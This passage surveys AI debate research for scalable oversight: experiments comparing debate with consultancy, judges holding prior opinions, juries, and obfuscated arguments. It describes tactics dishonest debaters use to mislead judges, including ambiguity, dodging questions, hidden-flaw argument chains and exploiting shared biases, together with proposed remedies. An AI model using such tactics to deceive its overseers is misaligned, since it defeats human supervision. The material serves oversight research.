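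Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 arguments, and a model that could not see the story picked the most persuasive one. A program checked every quotation against the text and labelled it verified or unverified. After three rounds, 21 human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 78% for consultancy and 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. The 60% comes from a separate test on fewer questions, so the 28-point gap is approximate.

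| Study | Debaters | What the judge could read | Rounds | With debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, first study | Paid writers | Whole story, 90 seconds | 1 | 68–72% | 72–74% with story and excerpts |
| Parrish and colleagues, second study | Paid writers | Whole story, 5 minutes per judgment | 2 | 72.2% | 74.8% with story and excerpts |
| Michael and colleagues | Mostly student debaters | Quotations only | 2.7 on average | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
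| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Quotations only | 3 | 88% | 78% with consultancy, 60% with no help |

Later work has found that debate has a similar advantage over consultancy outside fiction. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many already had opinions. They were right 70.1% of the time after a debate and 60.0% after a consultancy.

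### One debate, round by round

Michael and colleagues published a debate in which the judge changed sides. The debate was about why Pashkov, a Russian agent in the comic spy story "The Cool War", sold small arms to some Cubans. Debater A had the right answer, that Pashkov wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats for his own plans. Debater B had to argue that Pashkov wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge initially gave each answer a 50% chance of being right.

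In the opening statements, A quoted a passage late in the story in which two Cubans, arrested with a cache of weapons, say that a fat little Russian framed them. B quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The line sounds like a confession of motive, and the judge's probability for the right answer fell to 30%. The judge explained that A's evidence hadn't mentioned arms, and asked whether the fat little Russian was Pashkov.

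The judge had misread the quotation, which did mention arms. In the next round A pointed this out, rather indignantly, and quoted Pashkov describing himself as short and fat. B quoted more of the arms sale and said A's point about a stolen ambulance seemed irrelevant. The judge admitted the mistake, moved to 60%, and asked A exactly how Pashkov had framed the Cubans. The judge also asked B, for the second time, to quote the whole conversation about the sale.

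A then quoted the line in which Pashkov, who has taken an invoice from the Cubans, leaves it in a stolen car where the police will find it. B quoted as much of the conversation as the limit allowed, and the extract happened to include Pashkov slipping that invoice into his pocket. The judge reached 99% confidence in A's answer and ended the debate, noting that A's evidence came later in the story than B's and that B had not contested it.

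A judge who stopped after one round would have chosen the wrong answer. The move from 30% to 60% came largely from A correcting a misreading of evidence the judge already had, which a list of quotations can't do. The move to 99% depended more on the new quotation about the car.

In a consultancy on the same question, a human consultant defended the wrong answer for 11 turns. When the judge asked for evidence for the other side, the consultant mentioned the arrest but not the frame-up. The judge also asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, which the consultant supplied, but they didn't help. The judge correctly suspected that the consultant was hiding something, but in the end assigned the right answer a probability of 40%.

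The researchers chose these transcripts because debate had worked and consultancy had not, so the transcripts illustrate how debate can help but not how often it does.

### What made the difference

The successes differed from the failures in too many ways to identify a single cause, but some explanations fit the evidence better than others.

The judges in the failed experiments also had genuine quotations, so quotations cannot be the whole explanation. Those judges could also look through the story, which was more useful to them than reading arguments they mistrusted and let them answer correctly about three-quarters of the time before any argument began. Michael and colleagues, whose judges could not read the story, suspect that this difference was important. It also makes their set-up a better model of supervising an AI that knows far more than its judge.

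Questions from the judge seem to matter less than the debate about Pashkov suggests. Khan and colleagues ran some debates in which a person could question the debaters after each round and others in which the judge only read a finished transcript. Accuracy was the same. This surprised them, since questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever is unclear. Michael and colleagues had found in early trials that debates without a judge's comments were confusing and often ended too soon, but they did not measure the effect on accuracy. Speaking up would also have helped Irving and Askell's lay judge, who misunderstood the question without the honest debater realising it. Perhaps such cases are too rare to affect an average, or three fixed rounds give debaters enough time to clear up the obvious confusions.

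The debaters' skill probably matters. Human judges were less accurate when Khan and colleagues used weaker AI models as debaters. The GPT-4 debaters in the 2023 experiment were poor at finding evidence, and more than a third of what they quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. Yet the first human trial by Khan and colleagues used a similar version of GPT-4 without the step that selected the best argument, and accuracy did not fall below 86% in any of their trials of finished GPT-4 debates. Some of the improvement must therefore have come from other factors, such as the instructions to the debaters, the choice of judges or the questions.

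The successful experiments also gave judges more time and practice. Those at New York University trained for months, got feedback after every debate, and had no time limit for their decisions. Khan and colleagues trained 30 recruits and kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and explained their decisions best. The workers in the first failed experiment had 90 seconds. Varying that limit between 60 and 120 seconds made almost no difference in an early trial, but even two minutes is very little time to weigh two arguments about a story they had not read.

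### Whether more rounds helped

If repeated rebuttal helps judges find the truth, their accuracy should rise as a debate goes on. Only the second experiment by Parrish and colleagues tested this directly on people, and accuracy did not rise. The experiment compared one round with two, and its judges could consult the story, so it is weak evidence about longer debates between better debaters.

Michael and colleagues think the possibility of another round matters, as well as the rounds that take place. The last speaker in a debate with a fixed end can lie without fear of a reply, but if the judge can always ask for another round, every lie risks a rebuttal. Most of their debates were still short, with judges stopping after 2.7 rounds on average.

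They also found that in a quarter of the debates where the judge was wrong, the judge had stopped after a single round. In one, about a story called "The Avenger", the judge gave the wrong answer a 70% probability after the opening statements and wrote that there was unlikely to be any follow-up. In another 8% of the debates judged wrongly, the judge changed sides and stopped at once, before anyone could answer the new reasoning. Both habits look like mistakes, and it would be easy to require one more round. These percentages don't show that doing so would help, though, because judges may also have stopped after one round in many debates they got right, where the answer was obvious.

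The proper way to test whether more rounds help judges is to assign the number of rounds at random. When judges choose the number, they ask for more rounds on hard questions, so long debates could end in more mistakes even if every round helped. Khan and colleagues gave all their human judges three rounds, the fewest that let a debater criticise the other side and then defend against criticism. In a survey of 16 of the judges, none said they usually made up their minds after the first round, and 44% thought more than three would be useful. Khan and colleagues did vary the number for AI judges, whose accuracy was best after one or two rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) likewise found AI judges equally accurate after one round and two.

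Even a randomised test with stories would be hard to interpret, because each round brings new quotations as well as new arguments. In the 2023 experiment, the two debaters could together reveal 500 characters of a story per round, and the stories averaged 27,700 characters. After about 55 rounds, they could have quoted the whole story, and the judge could ignore their arguments and read it. Bowman (2023), one of the researchers, acknowledged this limit in a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*.

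In one of the AI debates about Pashkov, both debaters spent seven rounds returning to the line about a disturbance close to the United States and giving it opposite meanings. The judge reached the correct verdict, but the debate contributed very little to it. The judge began 60% confident in the right answer, spent most of the debate at 50%, and stopped at 65%, complaining that the argument had become circular.

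### How judges still went wrong

Both successful teams reviewed the debates that judges had got wrong and often found more than one cause. The honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46% of the misjudged human debates and 67% of the misjudged AI debates. In the AI debates, this was usually because the debater had missed a quotation that would have settled the question or had repeated an old one. Judges had overlooked clear arguments or evidence in 38% of the misjudged human debates and 25% of the misjudged AI debates.

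Consultancies, by contrast, often failed because the judge could not get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence. This happened in 52% of the mistaken judgments with human consultants and 74% of those with AI consultants. A judge who asks for contrary evidence and receives none can't tell whether the story contains none or the consultant is withholding it.

Both teams find this pattern encouraging, since better debaters should miss less evidence, while better consultants should hide it better. That is plausible, but examining only the judges' mistakes may make debate look easier to fix than it is. The honest side lost these debates, so they naturally reveal its errors. In many of the 84% that it won, the dishonest debater may have missed a more convincing lie. Michael and colleagues recognise this problem and say that finding such lies would require debaters who are under much more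 pressure to win.

About 13% of the human debates that judges got wrong involved a faulty question, so those mistakes were not really the judge's. In one, the question was about the specialties of two doctors in a story, and neither answer option was right. One debater pointed this out and tried to guess what the question's author had been thinking, while the other insisted that the doctors had no specialties. The ground truth here is the answer the question's author marked as correct, which is nearly always the true one.

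Confident mistakes are more worrying for oversight than uncertain ones, because a supervisor can set an uncertain verdict aside. In the human debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time. Even after months of practice, judges confidently chose the wrong answer on 6–7% of the questions, according to Bowman, who saw no easy way to reduce this. The judges of AI debates were better at recognizing when they might be wrong. Discarding every verdict below 75% confidence left about two-thirds of the questions, and the judges were 94% accurate on those.

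### Quotations or argument

One objection is that the debaters' arguments may have contributed nothing to these results. The judge starts without the story, the debaters provide excerpts from it, and a person with the right excerpts can answer the question. The failed experiments give this objection some support, because in them excerpts raised accuracy and arguments added nothing.

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges were less accurate with human consultants than with debaters, even though the consultants revealed more of the story (5.8% on average, against 3.5%). This is partial evidence that quotation alone does not explain the benefit of debate. The researchers suggest that debate makes a claim more trustworthy even without a quotation, because an opponent who has read the story has had the chance to refute it.

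This shows that the amount of quotation does not explain the benefit of debate. The benefit could still come entirely from which passages are quoted, with the debaters' own arguments adding nothing. A dishonest consultant quotes whatever supports one answer, while in a debate someone is always looking for quotations that support the other. Milgrom and Roberts describe a similar case, in which rivals each disclose the documents that help them.

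Some of Khan and colleagues' findings point that way. In their survey, 81% of the judges said they relied mostly on quotations. AI judges were more accurate when they saw only the quotations from each side than when they also saw the arguments, because the arguments helped the dishonest debater more. They were least accurate when they saw the arguments without quotations. Human judges may differ, and in at least one case, the debate about Pashkov, a person needed the argument to notice what a quotation said. Researchers could find out how common such cases are by showing people only the quotations from finished debates and comparing their accuracy with that of people who read the full transcripts. Neither team ran that comparison with human judges.

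Even if the objection is right, debate would still be useful wherever evidence can be quoted and checked. A supervisor who receives the best passages on both sides of a question from a very large body of text is much better off than one who hears from a single adviser. But the method would then depend on verified evidence, as Khan and colleagues accept. They write that without the quotation checker, a dishonest debater could make up a different story and the judge could not find out. They expect debates in other fields to need their own checkable evidence, such as experimental data in physics.

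Many questions that people would want to ask a very capable AI don't depend on a text hidden from the judge. Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent the debate method, told Quanta Magazine (*Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*) that the debaters in these tests know more than the judge, and that in tasks requiring reasoning their advantage might be of another kind. Quoting a chain of reasoning accurately does little to help a judge who can't follow it.

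### How hard it is to help at all

Debate compares well with consultancy partly because consultancy is a weak baseline. An adviser that is wrong half the time is useless to a judge who simply believes it. Real AI systems are right much more often, so believing them is a reasonable strategy and harder for debate to beat. If an AI answered 90% of these questions correctly, a judge who always agreed with it would be more accurate than the judges in either successful experiment. But the purpose of oversight is to catch the AI's mistakes, and that judge would never catch any.

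*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested ways to help people in this more realistic situation. It first re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On the factual questions, people who chatted with the model for longer were more often wrong, and those who didn't consult it at all did best. This suggests that people answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30% of two-choice questions, and the model is right on 75% of the rest. Alone, guessing when unsure, the person would score 65%. By deferring to the model when unsure, they would score 82.5% without detecting any of its errors. Once the model also correctly answers every question the person can, this strategy does no better than the model alone.

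In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered hard two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who could chat with it were right 69%, so their own judgment made the answers worse. Others also saw the model's arguments for both options, in effect a one-round debate. They scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

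The main experiment gave people much more opportunity to check the answers. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and then researched the question online. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to help them find out whether its answer was correct. The list did not help them overall. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

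Recchia and colleagues did not test debates with several rounds, and they say little can be learned from their results about whether more elaborate methods work. But their participants had time, internet access and a reason to be suspicious, and checking still made them more confident that the model's mistakes were correct. The judges of the science fiction debates started from an easier position because they had no answer in mind to confirm. In 91% of the 2023 sessions, the judge's opening probability was between 45% and 55%.

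## Judges who already hold an opinion

Someone judging a debate about an old science fiction story has no reason to want either answer to be true. On questions that matter more, judges have often made up their minds beforehand, and a well-known experiment suggests that hearing both sides could make their views more extreme.

### Mixed evidence on the death penalty

In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper chose 48 Stanford students with firm views on the death penalty, half for it and half against. Each student read about two studies the researchers had invented, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. For each study, the students first saw the result, then the methods, some criticisms and a reply to the critics, which made the material a little like a short debate.

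Supporters and opponents of the death penalty each thought the study that supported their own view was better conducted and more convincing. At the end, on a scale from −8 to +8, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against it. Both groups had reported moving in the direction of a study's result when they had seen only the result, but after reading the criticisms and replies, they reported moving towards their own side whichever study it was. The arguments may have given them reasons to dismiss the result they disliked. This fits the finding in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) that people spend longer examining arguments against their beliefs, look harder for ways to refute them, and judge them weaker.

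Later studies support the finding about how people rate evidence much better than the finding that they move apart. The Stanford students estimated their own change of attitude, and Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarization on capital punishment when they asked people to do this. But according to the appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, no replication that compared people's attitudes before and after the reading has found polarization. People who are asked how far an article moved them may partly be restating which side they are on. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) does report that some individuals become more extreme, but it calls genuine polarization "real but infrequent".

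The 1979 experiment also had no comparison group. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated it online with 118 people and found the same pattern of reported change, but larger. They also randomly assigned other participants to different mixtures of supporting, opposing and neutral studies. Among people with moderate views, each supporting study raised belief in deterrence by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and each opposing study lowered it by about as much. Among people with extreme views, an opposing study lowered belief by about 0.3 points, while the effect of a supporting study was too small to distinguish from zero. Two more experiments, on gun control and the minimum wage, found no reliable sign that any group moved against the evidence. The gun control experiment used a nationally representative sample of 2,122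 Americans and began about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that averages can hide a few people who moved against the evidence, but such people do not seem to be common.

Opinionated judges are therefore more likely to give unwelcome evidence too little weight than to react against it. Even real polarization would not prove that they were reasoning badly. Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that people who evaluate evidence without bias can still polarize, as with the two readers who drew opposite conclusions from a drug company's reports. Where bias is the problem, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed in *Considering the opposite* getting people to think about possibilities that conflict with their beliefs. A debate does this automatically because one debater always argues against the judge's opinion.

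### Judges with views on COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues tested whether debate helps judges who already hold an opinion. They screened 650 people and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones. Judges first gave an answer and a confidence rating, then read either a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or the arguments of a single GPT-4o consultant. Both formats had three rounds, and judges could ask questions. The table shows how often judges were right in the 448 sessions of each format.

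| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate improved both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. Consultancy made the mainstream judges worse and the sceptical judges better, and it is not clear why. As a result, debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptical ones (4.7 points, which was not statistically significant), a difference that Rahman and colleagues emphasise.

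The sceptics began only about two to four points less accurate than the mainstream judges, so general views on COVID-19 can't have had much influence on answers to these claims. Judges' confidence in each answer is a better guide to how well debate corrects a strong opinion. Among judges who began with the wrong answer, debate corrected 62% of those with low confidence, 50% of those with moderate confidence and 33% of those who were at least 70% confident. The 62% figure comes from very few sessions, but the pattern is what one would expect if firm opinions are harder to correct.

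Judges advised by a single consultant changed their minds too easily. They switched 51% of the time when they had started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, and 75% of the time when they had started with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often made judges resist, but most judges whose consultant disagreed with them changed their answer. Debate protected judges better, with mainstream judges going from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

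The paper also covers claims about climate change, but only AI models judged those. On COVID-19, AI judges instructed to adopt the background and beliefs of the human participants were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without such instructions. But in debates, they agreed with the person they were imitating no more often than GPT-4o did without the instructions (66% compared with 68% of the time).

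### Judges with mistaken ideas about technology

The COVID-19 judges were right more often than not before they read anything. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose less familiar subjects and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as quantum computers, 3D printing of human organs and images of black holes. They ran five experiments with 507 people in total, each of whom saw only one debate or consultancy.

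Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that people have built aircraft that fly faster than sound, or that nobody has managed to do so reliably. They then chose between two narrower ones. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the pair for three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. The dishonest debater also had to defend the false general belief, so in this debate it denied that a reliable supersonic airliner existed, while the honest debater pointed to Concorde's passenger service. The instructions told participants not to look anything up, and they had no verified quotations from a hidden text, so they had to decide which debater to believe.

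Among the 92 people who judged a debate on their own, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Among the 80 who read a consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within what chance would produce. Accuracy in the debates started low partly because Carro and colleagues kept the numbers of people with true and false general beliefs roughly equal. Those with a true general belief improved from 61.7% to 70.2%, and those with a false one improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing. The debate judges' final score, 53 right out of 92, is only modestly above chance. People guessing at random would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

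The individual changes of mind are more encouraging than the final score. In the debates, 4 of the 38 people who started with the right answer gave it up, while 19 of the 54 who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one. If people had been changing their answers at random, the two rates would have been similar. They were similar in the consultancies, where 18 of the 41 who started out right and 16 of the 39 who started out wrong gave up their answers.

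Two of the other experiments also had people read a debate and answer alone before discussing it with anyone. Across all three, the accuracy of the 324 judges rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Of the 157 who started with the right answer, 25 (16%) switched to a wrong one. Of the 167 who started with a wrong answer, 58 (35%) switched to the right one and about two-thirds stayed wrong. The ten-point improvement in accuracy is probably a better estimate of debate's effect than the 16 points in the first experiment, and with so many more judges it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

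Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit seems to transfer to related questions, but the evidence for this is weak. They asked 89 people one question before the debate and a different question on the same topic afterwards. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second, which was not significantly better than guessing (p = 1.0 after correcting for the number of tests). They note that 58.4% is almost the same as the 57.6% in the ordinary debates, but with groups this small, the true difference could be more than ten points in either direction.

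These people held their opinions weakly. Their average confidence before the debate was 58 out of 100, and the topics were deliberately obscure. The experiment therefore shows that debate can correct a mistaken impression, but it provides less evidence about whether debate can correct a conviction. Consultancy again raised people's average confidence, from 57 to 73, without making them more accurate.

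### AI judges with a belief written into their instructions

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges. These models probably knew many of the facts from their training, and most of the larger ones started at about 85–93% accuracy. Debate raised GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, largely because it favoured whichever argument came first. It was right 67.7% of the time when the true side came first and 27.3% when it came second.

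To imitate judges who start out wrong, the researchers wrote a false general belief into the models' instructions. Debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. It is hard to tell what these results show about belief, because the instructions told each model both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that did not change its mind may just have been playing its assigned role.

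### Whether a jury could correct a shared bias

Using several judges is an obvious remedy if one judge's opinion can distort a verdict. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical paper, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, in which Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries may reduce the risk.

Their best result for juries comes from human judges who never met. After the experiments, the researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = .028), the highest final accuracy for people in any of the experiments.

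Condorcet's jury theorem can explain most of what voting added. If three people judge independently and each is right 58.6% of the time, as the 324 individual judges were, their majority will be right about 63% of the time. But voting can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share. In half of the 72 groups, most members had started with the false general belief. With votes weighted by confidence, those groups were right 44.4% of the time after the debate, compared with 86.1% for the other groups.

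Adding jurors would help only against biases that most people don't have. The jury theorem implies that when most people share a bias, a larger jury is more likely to have a biased majority. If 60% of people have a bias that a dishonest debater can exploit, people with that bias will be the majority on 65% of randomly chosen juries of three and 75% of juries of eleven. A supervisor could instead choose jurors who disagree with each other, but would have to know in advance which bias mattered.

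Discussion did not help people either. In one experiment, 127 judges joined small online chats for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the chat and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another, 105 people each discussed the debate with two AI models. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

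One of the more worrying findings is that a false view may spread through a panel of AI judges more easily than a true one. Carro and colleagues made panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, giving some copies a true general belief in their instructions and others a false one. When in the minority, judges with the true belief abandoned a correct answer 25.8% of the time, while judges with the false belief adopted the correct answer 17.7% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, but they suggest that the false views were more persuasive or that the models given false beliefs held to them more firmly. The evidence that the models conformed to the majority is much stronger. Judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% of the time for those in the majority.

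Requiring these panels to agree reduced their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. But the researchers counted the 4.1% of panels that failed to agree as wrong, which could account for most of the drop.

Panels that mixed different AI models and gave them different personal backgrounds did better. On mixed panels of seven, minority judges with the true belief gave up the right answer 11.1% of the time, while those with the false belief adopted it 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised these panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of seven identical models fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%. This is the best evidence that a jury can correct some of its members' errors by talking, though it is unclear whether the mixture of models or the mixture of backgrounds helped. The models also differed in how readily they gave up a false belief they had been told to hold, and people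 who actually share a false belief may not differ in that way. Carro and colleagues did not try voting with the mixed panels, though voting had worked best for people.

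## Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

When judges got debates wrong in the experiments described so far, the cause was usually a bias, a lapse of attention or evidence that the honest debater had missed. Better judges and debaters should make fewer of these mistakes. But a debate can also fail when both debaters are skilled and the judge is careful, because a dishonest debater can present an obfuscated argument, which both debaters know or suspect is wrong but in which neither can find the flaw.

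### Debates about physics puzzles

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI ran into this problem in debates between people over questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need more understanding than calculation. In one puzzle, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the reader has to work out whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same. The debaters understood the physics and the judge did not, so the judge could not settle the question by reading the right passage of a hidden text.

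In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) aimed for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading a debate for at most ten minutes. The first debates, in which the two sides took turns writing whatever they liked, fell short of this even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The team then focused on finding out how the dishonest side was winning and changing the rules to stop it, so their findings are mostly observations about tactics, with few statistics. The table combines the tactics and remedies from this work and its December 2020 sequel.

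| What the dishonest debater did | The researchers' remedy |
|---|---|
| Dodged questions and steered the debate away from weak points | Debaters state separate claims, and each new round covers only one disputed claim |
| Used a phrase that could mean several things | Cross-examination of an earlier copy of the debater |
| Made claims that were all true but misleading together | Debaters can also dispute which answer the claims support |
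| Kept returning to the same question so that the debate never ended | Choosing the next claim costs a debater part of its score |
| Said 99.99% when the honest probability was 98% | A scoring rule that heavily penalises confident mistakes |

Ambiguity was especially hard to deal with. In a debate about an iceberg containing trapped air, one debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, its displacement does not increase. If it means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but it doesn't follow that the water spills over. The debater could switch between these meanings depending on which part of the argument the opponent attacked, and the trick was hard to explain to a judge in 250 characters.

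Cross-examination is meant to prevent this. The honest debater questions a copy of the opponent saved when it made the claim, asking, for example, whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the honest debater will attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. The honest debater then attacks whichever part is false on the meaning the copy gives, or shows the judge the contradiction if the copy's answers are inconsistent. Developers can save a copy of an AI model but not of a person, so the human debaters approximated the rule by going back and replaying the debate when an answer surprised the other side.

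### How to hide a flaw from yourself

These rules depend on the honest debater knowing which claim to attack. Elizabeth Barnes found a case where this failed while playing both sides of a question about two water pipes. Barnes believed that, without friction, water must squirt equally far from both pipes, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could cite Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say why. A judge might still prefer the perpetual motion argument, but would then be weighing two large arguments, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

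Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, concluded that a dishonest debater could probably make an argument whose flaw nobody can find for every physics question they had been studying. In their general recipe, the dishonest debater defends a false claim F by picking a statement A that neither debater can tell is true or false, then asserting both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second must be false, because F is false. If A is false, the first is false and the second is true by the rules of logic. The honest debater would have to know whether A is true to say which assertion is wrong. The dishonest debater can then defend each assertion in the same way with a new uncertain statement, and after seven rounds there are 128 assertions, only one of them false.

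Debaters can know that an argument is flawed without being able to find the flaw. Suppose that a very large number is the product of two different primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that it isn't prime, but neither can find its factors. The dishonest debater says that it is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into 100 ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. One of these claims is false, since one of the two primes must be smaller than the square root. The honest debater can say that an error exists but can't point to it. A judge who can check only one range, and picks it at random, has a 1% chance of finding the error.

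In the prime-counting game, by contrast, Bob won because he could always tell which half of Alice's claim was false. If he had to guess each time, he would need seven correct guesses in a row to find one false step among 128, so splitting the claim would be no better than picking a step at random.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that finding a number's factors is much harder than testing whether it is prime, so failing to find any proves little. They saw nothing similar that the honest debater could point out about the physics arguments.

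### Why a rule against them also punishes sound arguments

Suppose instead that all 100 steps are correct, and a dishonest critic says that there must be an error somewhere but can't find it. The judge hears much the same exchange as before. If the judge starts at even odds between a sound argument and one with a single hidden error, finding one step correct should raise their confidence that the argument is sound from 50% to 50.3%. Finding ten steps correct would raise it only to about 53%.

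Obfuscated arguments win if the judge accepts every argument in which nobody finds a specific flaw. But if the judge rejects an argument whenever the opponent insists that it has a flaw, a dishonest critic can defeat any long argument. Checking every step doesn't fully solve the problem, even when there is time for it, because a judge who wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps would reject at least one step in 63% of sound 100-step arguments. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the honest side could often win only if the judge was at least 99% sure about the final claims, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

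They looked for other signs that could distinguish the two kinds of argument. Length doesn't work, because honest arguments can be long too. Two of them had about 30 claims each before they were half written out. The judge also can't demand that debaters give their real reasons. A physicist, for example, may know from long experience that an approach to a problem goes wrong, but has to give a layperson a longer argument built from simpler ideas. The physicist might not notice an error in that argument, because physicists don't think about the problem that way.

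There is still little evidence that obfuscation is common. It comes from a small group working mainly on physics, who had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the arguments. Barnes said in 2025 that the honest debaters might have done better by relying on several independent lines of evidence. But if the problem is general, debate loses much of its original promise. The 2018 result about PSPACE assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the false step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with limited debaters, a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters have the resources to verify in full.

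### Writing out every step

One solution is to write out the whole argument instead of splitting claims. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras have one debater write out every step in enough detail for a person to judge it. The opponent checks every step and names a wrong one, and the judge checks only that step. The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the debaters' work as well as the judge's.

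This leaves nowhere to hide a flaw, but the debaters can no longer skip most of the argument. An AI that had written a large program would have to document why every part of it worked, in enough detail to answer any criticism in advance. If an argument splits into five parts at each of ten levels, the AI would have to write out almost ten million final steps.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting claims but gives the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, defends an answer. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each of her claims is to be true, and doesn't have to find her mistake.

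1. Alice gives an answer, and Bob gives a probability for it. Alice earns a small payment to the extent that his probability favours her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits her claim into a few smaller ones that would establish it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true together. These imply a new probability for the larger claim. If it differs from his earlier one in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
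4. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims, and the process repeats from step 2.
5. When the claim is small enough, the judge decides whether it is true. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the verdict, and whether she named the right direction.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Later rounds carry larger payments so that Bob can't profit by lying early and switching to honest estimates before the judge gets involved.

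The argument about the large number shows why obfuscation stops helping Alice. Bob gives her answer a probability of 0%. When she produces her 100 claims, he says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which makes each claim 99% likely to be true. His numbers are consistent, so Alice gains nothing in step 3. If she picks a claim and says that 99% is too low, she will gain 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and lose 0.99 in the other, so on average she gains nothing. To gain on average, she would need to know more than Bob about where the flaw is. Real splits would have to be much smaller than 100 claims, because the guaranteed limit on Bob's workload grows exponentially with the number of claims in each split.

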